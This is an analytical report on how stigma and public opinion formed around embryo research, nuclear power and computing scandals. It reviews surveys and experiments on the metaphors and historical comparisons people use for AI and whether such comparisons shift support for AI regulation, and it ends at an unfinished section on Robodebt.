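Britain limited the research itself. After the birth of the first test-tube baby in 1978, the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. In its 1984 report, the committee proposed letting scientists study an embryo for up to 14 days, under licence from a new authority. At about that point, the first trace of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. A fixed number of days also made the limit easy to check.

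Parliament put these proposals into law in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work the following year. Every laboratory that uses human embryos needs the Authority's permission, whether its funding is public or private, and keeping an embryo beyond the limit is a crime. In 2001 Parliament extended the permitted purposes of research to cover stem cells. Britain therefore controlled private researchers more tightly than the United States did, but allowed public funding for research that the US government would not fund.

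The British system may have prevented stigma by assuring people that someone was in charge. *The Times* covered stem cells fairly steadily in the 2000s, without the surges that Rachul and colleagues found in the *New York Times* in 2001 and from 2004 to 2006. But Canadian coverage was steady too, and Canada did not pass a law until 2004. The small rises in the *Globe and Mail* coincided with Bush's policies. This suggests that American politics was the exception, and that coverage could stay steady without an early regulator.

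Britain was also divided at first. Seven of the Warnock committee's 16 members dissented from some of its proposals on research. In February 1985, a bill that would have banned embryo research passed its first major vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, although its opponents later used up the time for debating it. By April 1990, MPs supported research by 364 to 193. In between, scientists and patients had campaigned hard, and research bodies had set up a voluntary licensing scheme. Warnock's proposal for a statutory regulator probably helped by giving hesitant MPs an alternative to both a ban and unregulated research, but the regulator itself cannot have caused the change because it did not exist yet.

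The United States had a similar idea first. In 1979 a federal ethics board found embryo research acceptable up to 14 days, but the government let the board lapse the next year, and no project could receive federal money without its approval. An early regulator seems to need politicians willing to keep it going. Keeping one going was easier in Britain, where MPs voted on embryo research according to conscience and abortion did not divide the main parties as it did in America.

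### The Hwang fraud and the polls

In 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk announced that his team had extracted stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 he claimed to have made 11 stem cell lines matched to patients. Both claims were false. It emerged in late 2005 that some of the human eggs had come from paid donors and others from junior members of his team, who may not have felt free to refuse. The journal *Science* retracted his papers in January 2006.

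Gallup asked Americans about stem cell research before and after the scandal, as part of a poll series it has run every May since 2002.

| May of | Morally acceptable | Morally wrong | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 52% | 39% | Nine months after Bush's limits |
| 2004 | 54% | 37% | Before California's vote |
| 2005 | 60% | 33% | Before the Hwang scandal |
| 2006 | 61% | 30% | After the Hwang scandal |
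| 2009 | 57% | 36% | Two months after Obama's reversal |
| 2014 | 65% | 27% | Obama's rules in force |
| 2020 | 66% | 31% | Obama's rules still in force |
| 2025 | 63% | 29% | Obama's rules still in force |
| 2026 | 59% | 29% | Four months after the NIH pause |

Hwang's fraud, one of the most notorious in modern science, therefore left American opinion almost unchanged. This is good evidence that a scandal does not automatically create a stigma, but it is not a demanding test. Gallup cites a survey in which only 7% of Americans were following the news about Hwang very closely. The *New York Times* covered the affair largely as a matter of professional ethics, in which the culprit was a dishonest scientist and the remedy was better supervision. The fraud also had no bearing on whether an embryo has a right to life.

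South Korea would be a better test, since the whole country followed the story. Many Koreans initially turned on the journalists who exposed Hwang, and some women offered him their eggs. Kim's *Media framing of stem cell research* found that two British newspapers, *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph*, came to share a hopeful frame of medical achievement between 2000 and 2008, a period that includes the fraud.

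The long series is also hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy coverage of a controversy increases opposition. *Is belief larger than fact*, an analysis of 13,249 newspaper articles, found that coverage peaked in 2001 and 2005. Acceptance was eight points higher in 2005 than in 2002, possibly because much of the coverage was about patients and cures. The four-point fall in 2026 is small enough to be chance, and the share calling the research wrong did not rise.

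Overall support for embryonic stem cell research stayed stable, but the parties moved apart. Between 2006 and 2012, the share who found the research acceptable rose from 68% to 72% among Democrats and fell from 51% to 44% among Republicans, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *America*, which reproduces Gallup's results.

Many people also did not hold these views firmly. Just after Bush announced his limits in 2001, 60% approved of them, but by 2005, 53% wanted looser restrictions or none. Federal policy has depended more on who was president than on public opinion. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, a study of a Swiss referendum, also found citizens more supportive than politicians.

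### Moral objections to AI

Some people also object to what AI does when it works as intended. A novelist may resent a company for training a model on her books without asking. Other people think a machine should never decide to kill someone, or pose as a friend to a lonely child, however reliably it does so. Neither pre-market approval based on safety tests nor a pause until safety can be evaluated would resolve these objections. Surveys that ask only whether people are worried about AI can't separate them from fear of accidents. A better question would be whether people would still object if the system were perfectly safe.

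The American compromise on stem cells would be hard to copy, because private companies pay for most of the development of advanced AI. A government could refuse to buy systems made or used in ways that many citizens find wrong, but the companies would have plenty of other customers. The British approach fits these objections better because it sets a clear limit on a particular practice, whoever is paying. But it needs a limit that inspectors can check, and counting 14 days is much easier than establishing whether a soldier really made the decision to fire.

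Sometimes a different method removes the objection. Reprogrammed adult cells let scientists do much of their work without destroying embryos, and a model trained only on books whose authors had agreed might satisfy the novelist. But someone who thinks a child's friends should be human would object to an AI friend however it was trained.

Moral objections can become policy without majority support. In Gallup's yearly polls, the share of Americans who called embryonic stem cell research wrong never rose above 39%, but a president who shared their objection restricted its federal funding for most of a decade.

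## Which comparisons people make when they think about AI

AI can inherit stigma from older technologies only if people link them. To see whether they do, researchers have asked people to describe AI in their own words. Pollsters have also asked people to rate AI alongside other technologies and dangers. People often mention brains, tools, robots and search engines in their answers. They hardly ever mention nuclear power or GM food, but the questions rarely gave them a reason to.

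### How people in Britain explain AI

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,911 UK adults that Diffusion, a research group Stone directs, ran between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The survey, in which 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, also asked people to imagine explaining AI to a friend who knew little about it, including "what it might mean for us all". Diffusion could sort 2,758 of the answers by their metaphors, and only 6.3% contained none.

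| Type of metaphor | What people said AI was like | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Body or mind | A brain, or a computer trying to be human | 23.8% |
| Machine | A tool or system, such as a bigger version of autocorrect | 21.9% |
| Mythical | Something from science fiction or beyond human control | 10.8% |
| Inauthentic | A fake that looks and sounds real | 8.2% |
| Power and hierarchy | A digital assistant or junior helper | 7.5% |
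| Relationships | A friend who is an expert in everything | 5.3% |
| Animal | A creature that people feed and manage | 4.2% |

The mythical answers come closest to an inherited fear, because someone who mentions the Terminator is judging AI by a film from 1984. But unlike a scandal, a film leaves no victims, and no official has to admit to having been wrong.

The survey answers show which images of AI come to mind first, but they can't show that people never connect AI with nuclear power or GM food. Nobody asked respondents what AI's dangers resemble, and someone telling a friend what AI is has little reason to mention Chernobyl. Diffusion might also have counted a comparison to a reactor under "machine". People might still find comparisons they didn't mention convincing if a politician suggested them.

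Some of the metaphors may also mean very little. Diffusion counted a description of AI as a tool "fed lots and lots of information" as an animal metaphor, then suggested that people who talk this way may think of a regulator as an animal handler. The verb "fed" is weak evidence for that.

### The gap between the public and elites

Diffusion compared the public's answers with 465 metaphors from parliamentary debates, company executives, officials, campaigners and academics. About 19% of these elite metaphors described AI as a journey, with talk of paths and next steps, compared with 2.3% of the public's. Another 6% described it as a race, which the public almost never did. Comparisons to minds and machines made up nearly half of the public's metaphors but about 13% of the elite ones.

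Diffusion treats this comparison as a rough guide because the elite sample is small. The difference between the two tasks is probably a bigger problem. A minister announcing an AI strategy talks about where the country is going, but might well say that AI is like a brain if asked to explain to a friend what it is.

Diffusion also found that about 8% of the public's metaphors for AI were about power and status, while none of the elites' were, and concluded that the public sees AI as a question of power first. That conclusion fits poorly with its own example of a person who compared AI to a junior helper. The finding that 68% expect the wealthy to benefit most is much better evidence that people worry about power.

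### Does age make a difference?

People aged 55 and over are old enough to remember Chernobyl and mad cow disease. If those events left a general distrust of technology, it should be strongest in this group. People in this group were the most worried about AI, at 78%, compared with 63% of those aged 18 to 24.

Almost 15% of the over-55s used metaphors that described AI as something fake, nearly four times the share among the youngest adults. That looks more like a reaction to doctored pictures than a memory of nuclear accidents or infected beef. Older people were also less likely to have used AI, which could explain some of their worry.

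Mythical metaphors were most common, at 18%, among a group that Diffusion calls Alarmed Populists, who make up about a fifth of the public. Nearly all of them are worried about AI, and only 3% trust the government to control it. Science fiction may have made them anxious, or anxious people may use science fiction to express what they already feel. Diffusion used people's level of concern to define the group, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

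### How Americans describe AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans a similar question in *From tools to thieves*. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked for the best metaphor for how AI works. People completed the sentence "AI is like" and gave a reason. They collected 12 months of answers between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 after discarding some that looked too much like ChatGPT's own.

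Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged those groups by hand into 20. People most often compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) or a computer (7%). Another 4% compared it to a genie or fortune-teller, 1% to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

When Americans compared AI with an existing technology, they usually chose one they use themselves. None of the 20 groups of answers is about a dangerous older technology. Historical comparisons appear mainly in a group the researchers call "future shaper", which contains 5% of the answers. One person in this group thought AI would make everyone lazier, as smartphones had, and compared it to giving a caveman a device that makes fire and wheels. In an appendix to the study, one answer mentions nuclear proliferation and others mention the light bulb and the internet.

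### Comparisons in the news

Americans had many chances to hear AI compared to nuclear technology during those months. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for the most powerful AI, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites. The same month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, the release of the film *Oppenheimer* prompted more comparisons between AI developers and the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

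Cheng and colleagues began their survey that May, with a gap in July because of technical problems. No group of nuclear metaphors appeared in the answers, though one might have if the headlines had given people a new standard picture of AI. This suggests that a comparison can be prominent in the news without becoming the way most people think about AI. The evidence is modest, because the researchers asked how AI works, and a comparison to a nuclear bomb would be a strange answer to that question.

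Later commentary includes a wider range of comparisons, such as Chernobyl and genetic engineering in 2025, and vaccines and the 2008 financial crisis in 2026. We can't tell from these examples how often people make each comparison, but nearly all of them come from experts and commentators, which fits the view that AI inherits little from the past.

### How much a metaphor reveals about trust

The metaphor a person chooses for AI only weakly predicts whether they trust it. Cheng and colleagues found that people's age, gender and race, how much they used AI, and when they took the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3%. For willingness to use AI in future, the corresponding figures were 10% and 2%.

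A few metaphors were more closely linked to trust in AI than the rest. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more.

The researchers also used software to score how warm, competent and human-like each answer made AI seem. These scores explained a further 6% of the variation in trust, bringing the total to 21%. Cheng and colleagues describe the combined gain, from 12% to 21%, as a 75% increase, which is correct but makes it sound larger than it is. The scoring is also rough, since it rated the answer "Shoddy thief" as warm.

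Even the small link between metaphors and trust could run in either direction. Calling AI a thief might make someone distrust it, but a writer who already distrusts it because a company copied her work would probably choose the same word. People who trust AI also don't necessarily oppose rules for it, since someone may rely on a chatbot every day and still want an independent regulator.

Older Americans trusted AI more than younger ones, the opposite of the pattern in Britain. This is weak evidence against the idea that memories of nuclear accidents make people suspicious of AI. But the older group started at about age 38, so many people in it were born after Three Mile Island.

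Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average warmth score of Americans' descriptions of AI rose by 41%, as more people compared AI to a teacher or friend and fewer to a computer. In 2026, Gallup reported that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes, so their descriptions may be less friendly now.

### AI beside other technologies

Americans rate AI more like social media than like any other familiar technology. YouGov asked 2,177 American adults in February and March 2026 how six technologies had affected their own lives and society.

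| Technology | Positive effect on own life | Positive effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 72% | 77% |
| The internet | 72% | 65% |
| Smartphones | 66% | 61% |
| Television | 55% | 56% |
| Social media | 35% | 26% |
| AI | 30% | 29% |

People rated the personal effects of AI and social media almost identically. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by four points for AI and five for social media. They rated both technologies' effects on society more negatively, with negative answers exceeding positive ones by 14 points for AI and 27 for social media. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, had also found in August 2025 that AI's net rating was close to social media's.

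The similar ratings of social media and AI are consistent with the idea that disappointment with the technology industry has carried over to AI. A general hostility to computing would not easily explain them, since large majorities still think well of computers and the internet. But the ratings do not prove that people's experience of Facebook shaped their opinion of AI. People may dislike the two for different reasons, such as social media's effect on teenagers and AI's possible effect on their jobs.

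YouGov also chose which technologies to include. Its list contained only consumer electronics and online services, so it could not show whether people feel about AI as they do about nuclear power or GM food. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, describes a 2025 poll that instead grouped AI with industries that have high greenhouse gas emissions. It found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry, but the gap was narrowest for AI, at 13 points.

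These lists could themselves prompt comparisons. Someone who has just answered questions about polluting industries may be more likely to see AI as one of them.

### AI beside nuclear war

Americans were much less likely to expect extinction from AI than from nuclear war when a poll listed both. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). AI came fifth with 16%, just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis.

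The heads of the leading AI companies had put AI alongside nuclear war more than two years earlier. Most Americans evidently did not rank the two together, even if they had heard the comparison. People aged 65 and over, the group most likely to remember the Cold War, were less likely to choose AI (11%) than those under 30 (21%).

The limit of three choices makes AI look less frightening than it otherwise might. Among Democrats, 56% used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which may be why fewer Democrats chose AI (12%, against 18% of Republicans). A person who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity could also leave it out because they think three other things are likelier. When Quinnipiac asked about AI alone in September 2026, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. Some of the difference comes from the wording,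 and some may come from AI incidents in the year between the two polls.

Many people connect AI with nuclear weapons more literally, by worrying that AI could take control of them. In the UK survey, Stone found that 32% were extremely concerned about this and another 21% were very concerned. More people were extremely concerned about fake photographs and videos (51%) and the loss of privacy (36%). People also thought the loss of privacy was more likely than AI seizing nuclear weapons.

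People can fear that AI will launch missiles without comparing AI to a past technology. They don't have to think that AI resembles a missile, or that governments should regulate AI companies as they regulate nuclear plants. The obvious remedy for this fear is to keep AI away from the weapons.

### The question pollsters have not asked

No published survey appears to have asked people directly which past technology AI resembles in its dangers. Gallup's *AI* describes a fairly similar question from a June 2025 poll, in which Americans chose between two descriptions of AI. 49% said AI was "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people would learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49% said it was "very different from the technological advancements that came before" and threatened to harm humans and society.

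Each option combined an opinion about whether AI was good or harmful with an opinion about how new it was. Respondents could not say that AI was harmful in much the same way as social media, or that it was completely new and wonderful. Anyone who called AI a threat also had to call it unlike anything before it, so these answers are weaker evidence against the theory of inherited stigma than they first appear.

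Americans' answers differed much more by how often they used generative AI than by age or gender, and most demographic groups were split almost evenly. Among people who used it every day, 71% saw AI as one more technological advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who are already relaxed about it may be more willing to try it.

Other pollsters have asked how important AI will be compared with older technologies, but not how dangerous. In the same Gallup poll, 56% expected AI to have more impact on society than the internet, and 52% expected it to have more impact than the telephone.

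The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. On average, members of the public expected AI to reach 7.25 by 2040, and experts expected 8.06. A high score does not indicate danger, since electricity changed almost everything and few people now dread it.

A better survey would first ask people whether AI's dangers remind them of anything, without offering a list. It could then give them a choice of nuclear power, GM food, social media and "nothing", and ask what the resemblance is. A person who chooses nuclear power because accidents can spread across borders may want different rules from one who chooses it because companies hid the risks.

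Even then, people might name a comparison that had just occurred to them and had never affected their opinion of AI. Researchers need a split-sample experiment to find out whether comparisons change opinion.

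## Whether hearing a historical comparison changes opinion

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich found some early experimental evidence that a historical comparison can change what people want done. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 42 political science students how to respond to an invented crisis in which a totalitarian country was threatening a small democracy. Some read a version with details that recalled the Second World War, and others read one that recalled Vietnam. The details had no bearing on the decision, but those who read the Second World War version chose intervention more often.

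Gilovich got a similar result with 14 sportswriters and 18 American football coaches. They rated hypothetical college players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. If historical comparisons work the same way, a politician who mentions Chernobyl in a speech about AI might influence even listeners who would not say that AI resembles a reactor.

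Forty-two students is a small sample for that conclusion. The crisis was also fictional, so the students had no earlier opinion of it, but most people have already heard or read something about AI, and many use it. Later experiments on real events and technologies have mostly found smaller effects.

### Applying old lessons to current events

Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, ran four experiments with 1,282 people in all, most of them in Belgium and Britain. In the first two, participants read that the Second World War happened either because the victors of the previous war had treated Germany too harshly at Versailles in 1919 or because Britain and France had appeased Hitler at Munich in 1938. They then read a made-up news article that described the United States as either tough or conciliatory in its nuclear negotiations with Iran. Someone who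 applied the lesson of Munich would expect trouble from a conciliatory approach, and someone who applied the lesson of Versailles would expect it from a tough one.

Across all four experiments, the lessons had almost no effect on what people expected to happen. The average difference was 0.08 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. The effect was 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current event and close to zero among the well informed.

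The results varied a good deal between experiments. Only the third, about air strikes on terrorist groups, had a clear effect on participants as a whole, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which group was more pessimistic. Ghilani and colleagues noticed the importance of knowledge while exploring the data from their first experiment, then predicted it for the other three, which makes the finding more believable.

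If the same pattern holds for AI, historical comparisons would most influence the people who follow the subject least. But these experiments measured what people expected to happen, and someone can expect a disaster and still oppose a law meant to prevent it.

### Reminding Americans of nuclear accidents

The closest experiment on a technology is about nuclear power. Boscarino (2016), in *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?*, tested a tactic that Greenpeace had used in April 2011, when it hung a banner with those words in New York's Grand Central Station. The banner named two past disasters and implied that Indian Point, a nuclear plant in New York State, could be next.

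The Marist Poll interviewed 2,544 American adults for this split-sample experiment in August and December 2015. Before answering questions about nuclear power, people in the four groups heard different introductions:

- The first group heard no introduction.
- The second heard a short account of the Fukushima disaster.
- The third heard the same account, with a comparison to Chernobyl.
- The fourth heard the same account, with a comparison to Three Mile Island.

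In all three introductions, people heard that some thought the disaster illustrated the dangers of nuclear power, while others thought nuclear power was still a reliable, domestic source of energy.

People who heard about the accidents were no more likely to call nuclear power unsafe or to oppose it, whichever accidents they heard about. They were only slightly less likely to answer "unsure". Boscarino had expected the comparisons to turn people against nuclear power, and had expected Three Mile Island to have the bigger effect because it happened in the United States.

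Age made no difference either. People aged 45 and over were at least in their mid-teens when Chernobyl exploded, but hearing about the accidents affected them no more than it affected younger people. This is evidence against the idea that a comparison works by reviving the fears of people who lived through the event.

The same might not happen with AI. Most Americans already associate nuclear power with accidents, so they learn little from a reminder, but a comparison between AI and Chernobyl might be new to them. A balanced introduction in a telephone or online poll also has a much weaker influence than weeks of alarming news. Support for new nuclear plants fell sharply after the accident at Three Mile Island.

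Some comparisons may also be more persuasive because they explain how something works. Boscarino cites a 2013 experiment by Guy and colleagues, who compared carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere to water filling a bathtub. People who read this comparison were more likely to want action on climate change now. The comparison helps people understand why the problem gets worse as long as emissions continue, whereas hearing the name "Chernobyl" doesn't help them understand how a reactor or an AI system might fail.

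### Did Republicans react differently?

In Boscarino's most surprising result, Republicans who heard any of the three introductions were more likely to call nuclear power safe than those who heard none.

| Party | Share of sample | "Safe", no introduction | "Safe", any introduction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35.8% | 46.5% | 43.4% | −3.1 |
| Republicans | 28.6% | 64.5% | 75.1% | +10.6 |
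| Independents | 35.6% | 63.6% | 65.1% | +1.5 |

When parties move in opposite directions, an overall figure can hide the changes. To see how far that happened here, we can multiply each party's change by its share of the sample and add the results:

(0.358 × −3.1) + (0.286 × 10.6) + (0.356 × 1.5) ≈ +2.5 points

The share of all respondents who called nuclear power safe therefore rose from about 57.7% to 60.2%. A decline among Democrats offset only about a third of the increase among Republicans. The overall change looks small mainly because fewer than three in ten respondents were Republicans. A survey of this size cannot reliably distinguish a change of 2.5 points from chance.

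Boscarino suggests that Republicans engaged in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits one's existing beliefs or group loyalties. They already liked nuclear power more than Democrats did, so hearing about its accidents may have led them to defend it. Research on the Fukushima disaster gives this some support. *Reconciling nuclear risk* found that British supporters of nuclear power kept their opinion after the disaster by stressing that the country needed it. Boscarino also cites a 2014 American study by Yeo and colleagues, in which conservatives saw less risk in nuclear power after Fukushima than before, while liberals saw much more.

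A simpler explanation is that Republicans liked the argument about a reliable, domestic source of energy. The group that heard no introduction did not hear that argument either, so the experiment cannot separate the argument's effect from the effect of mentioning the accidents.

The Republican result could also be due to chance. Under the usual 5% threshold, a message with no effect still has a 5% chance of producing a "statistically significant" result in each test. Testing three parties separately raises the chance of at least one such false positive to about 14%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of groups, which lowers it to 1.7% here. If the introductions had no effect, a result at least as strong as the Republican one would occur 2.1% of the time, so it narrowly misses the corrected threshold. Boscarino also tested other subgroups and found that people living within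 50 miles of a nuclear plant became less likely to want more nuclear power.

Republicans' answers to a second question, whether they supported nuclear power, easily pass the stricter threshold. But that test detects any change in how responses were spread across the four answer options. Strong support rose from 34.7% to 49.1%, and strong opposition also rose, from 11.9% to 15.9%. Total support rose by about eight points, which by a rough calculation narrowly misses even the usual threshold.

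A significant result in one party also does not prove that the parties reacted differently. Judging by the published figures on safety, differences this large between the parties' reactions would occur about one time in ten even if the introductions affected everyone alike. The percentages also imply that only about 120 Republicans heard no introduction, and a sample that small has a margin of error of about nine points.

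These figures come from a conference draft, but Boscarino's 2019 journal article has the same overall conclusions. The Republican reaction is worth testing again, but it is too uncertain to show that frightening comparisons make supporters more determined.

If it is real, a campaigner who compares AI with nuclear power to argue for strict rules might instead reassure some Republican listeners.

### Messages about AI itself

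Experiments on public opinion about AI have mostly tested warnings and promises, not historical comparisons. They still give some idea of how easily a message can change opinion, and whether it changes support for rules or only beliefs about the technology.

For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. One group read a sentence about AI improving lives and solving problems. A second read that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

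The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding it and banning it. People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and those who read the warning averaged 2.41, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence.

Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures of menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, which comes close to testing the comparison between AI and science fiction that some people make unprompted. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw these pictures with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. A frightening image may strengthen a written warning, though the combined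 effect was small.

Longer messages seem to have larger effects. In an American experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a similar article on its risks, or a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks made people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas of life 0.80 points more negative. It increased the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article on benefits made expectations more positive but did not reduce support for regulation.

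People who read about the risks also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, which is a demanding version of the precautionary principle. The same article made people more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones. Studies rarely measure distrust spreading from one technology to something broader, as it did here. However, this result doesn't show that AI inherits stigma from earlier technologies, because the distrust began with AI.

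The method had a weakness. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people who saw only the definition had no article to read. That group may therefore have kept more impatient or inattentive people, who might have answered differently whatever they read.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found an even bigger gap between how much messages changed beliefs and how much they changed support for policy. They gave 2,142 Americans a positive message about AI saving energy, a negative message about how much energy it uses, or no message. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29.4 points. It raised their support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The positive message reduced that support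 by 4.2 points, but this effect was not statistically significant.

The evidence for even the 5.4-point increase is a little weak. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a change in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had registered their prediction beforehand, but the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. Many people also already wanted regulation. Average support without any message was about 42 on the same scale, so some respondents may have had little room to become more supportive.

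The experiment also suggests that people treat different kinds of AI as one thing. The positive message was about using AI to make buildings more efficient, but it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. The negative message, about the energy that AI uses, reduced how much people expected to use AI in future. Anyone who hopes to stigmatize only the dangerous kinds of AI would have to overcome this tendency.

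FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports on the largest set of surveys, with 7,867 American adults, but the institute ran them between July 2022 and March 2023. It tested 32 messages by comparing people who read a message with people who read nothing. Some messages compared AI with an amplifier or an echo, and others described a system rigged by the wealthy or explained that AI is only as good as its data. None compared AI with an earlier technology controversy.

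Some of these messages changed how people understood AI. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose 6.5% when the message described AI as an echo of society's biases and mentioned powerful people's interests, and 1.75% when it didn't mention those interests. But researchers who test 32 messages against several outcomes should expect a few significant results by chance. The FrameWorks Institute also asked about policies, such as requiring federal approval of the data used to train AI, but the results it charted to support its recommendations all measure people's understanding.

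Both experiments changed people's beliefs more than their support for policy. In the 2024 experiment, the effect on support for regulation was about a quarter of the effect on expectations. In the energy experiment, it was less than a fifth of the effect on beliefs. Someone who argues for AI rules by comparing AI to Chernobyl could therefore make many people think worse of AI but persuade only a few of them to support a new law.

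### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have tested whether, or by how much, comparing AI with nuclear technology, GM food or medicines changes people's support for AI safety rules.

A good test would give randomly chosen groups short messages of equal length, each comparing AI with one older technology. The comparisons could suggest different remedies. The last column below contains guesses that the experiment would check.

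| Comparison | Warning about AI | Rule that might gain support |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A failure could harm people in several countries | A regulator with power to stop systems, or a pause |
| Nuclear weapons | Rival countries could race to build dangerous systems | An international body |
| GM food | People could be using it without knowing | Labelling |
| Medicines | It could have harmful effects that nobody has tested for | Pre-market approval |

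Each message would need a matching version that gives the same warning without mentioning the older technology. Otherwise, if people who read about Chernobyl became more supportive of a regulator, researchers could not tell whether the history or the warning about a failure that crosses borders had persuaded them. Adding a group that reads no message would bring the experiment to nine groups.

The researchers should ask about each rule separately and say clearly that the government would enforce it. They should record people's party and knowledge of AI before showing them anything, and register in advance which subgroups they plan to compare. Some participants should also read a reply to the comparison, as they would in a real political argument. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read both the hopeful sentence and the warning averaged 2.55, close to the 2.50 of those who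 read neither. A second survey some weeks later could check whether any change lasted.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 60% of people support pre-market approval after reading the plain warning, and researchers want to know whether the comparison with medicines raises this to 65%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

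The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. The part in the second brackets allows for chance variation in answers between samples. The final figure is the shift squared, so small shifts require far more people. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 people per group, but a rise from 60% to 62% would take more than 9,000.

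Five points is a reasonable shift to look for. It equals about 0.1 standard deviations, which is slightly more than the average effect Ghilani and colleagues found and less than the gap between Bingaman and colleagues' hopeful and alarming sentences. Nine groups of 1,470 would require about 13,200 people. Researchers with less money could start with one comparison, its twin and a group that reads no message, which would require about 4,400.

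Testing whether a party reacts differently would require a much larger sample. Even detecting a five-point shift among Republicans would take about 1,470 Republicans in each group. If Republicans were as common as in Boscarino's sample, that would mean surveying more than 5,000 people for each message.

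## Whether recent computing scandals count for more than older ones

People who worry about AI may be thinking of failures with ordinary software rather than of reactors or GM food. Governments and companies have had many such failures in the past 25 years, and these resemble AI more closely than a nuclear accident does. Some of the organizations responsible now use or sell AI. If people have these failures in mind, the failures could explain a good deal of distrust in AI, even though hardly anyone compares it to Chernobyl.

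### Robodebt, the Dutch benefits affair and Horizon

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2016 to 2020 and tried to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned too much to qualify. Its main fault was that it took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, even though benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, the system would divide her A$26,000 by 26 and calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits.

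The woman then had to prove the debt was wrong. Moynihan explains in *Robodebt* that the government treated people who didn't reply to its letters as having accepted the debt. People who clicked "Next" on a web page without reading to the end also admitted the debt by accident. Staff reported problems in early 2016, but the government kept the scheme going until a court ruled it unlawful. Nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts cancelled. The government had hoped the scheme, which involved no AI, would save A$4.77 billion, but it ended up agreeing to a A$1.8 billion settlement.

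The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve machine learning. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and often demanded that they repay years of benefits because of a small mistake on a form. From 2013 a self-learning model helped choose which claims officials should check, and it counted not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk. But officials made the accusations, and a harsh reading of the law made the debts ruinous. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

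Horizon, which also had no AI, was accounting software that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Bugs made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and some went to prison.

In all three cases, officials assumed that the people a computer had flagged were at fault and left them to prove otherwise. The lesson is easy to apply to AI, whether or not the original system used AI.

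### Do Australians think of Robodebt?

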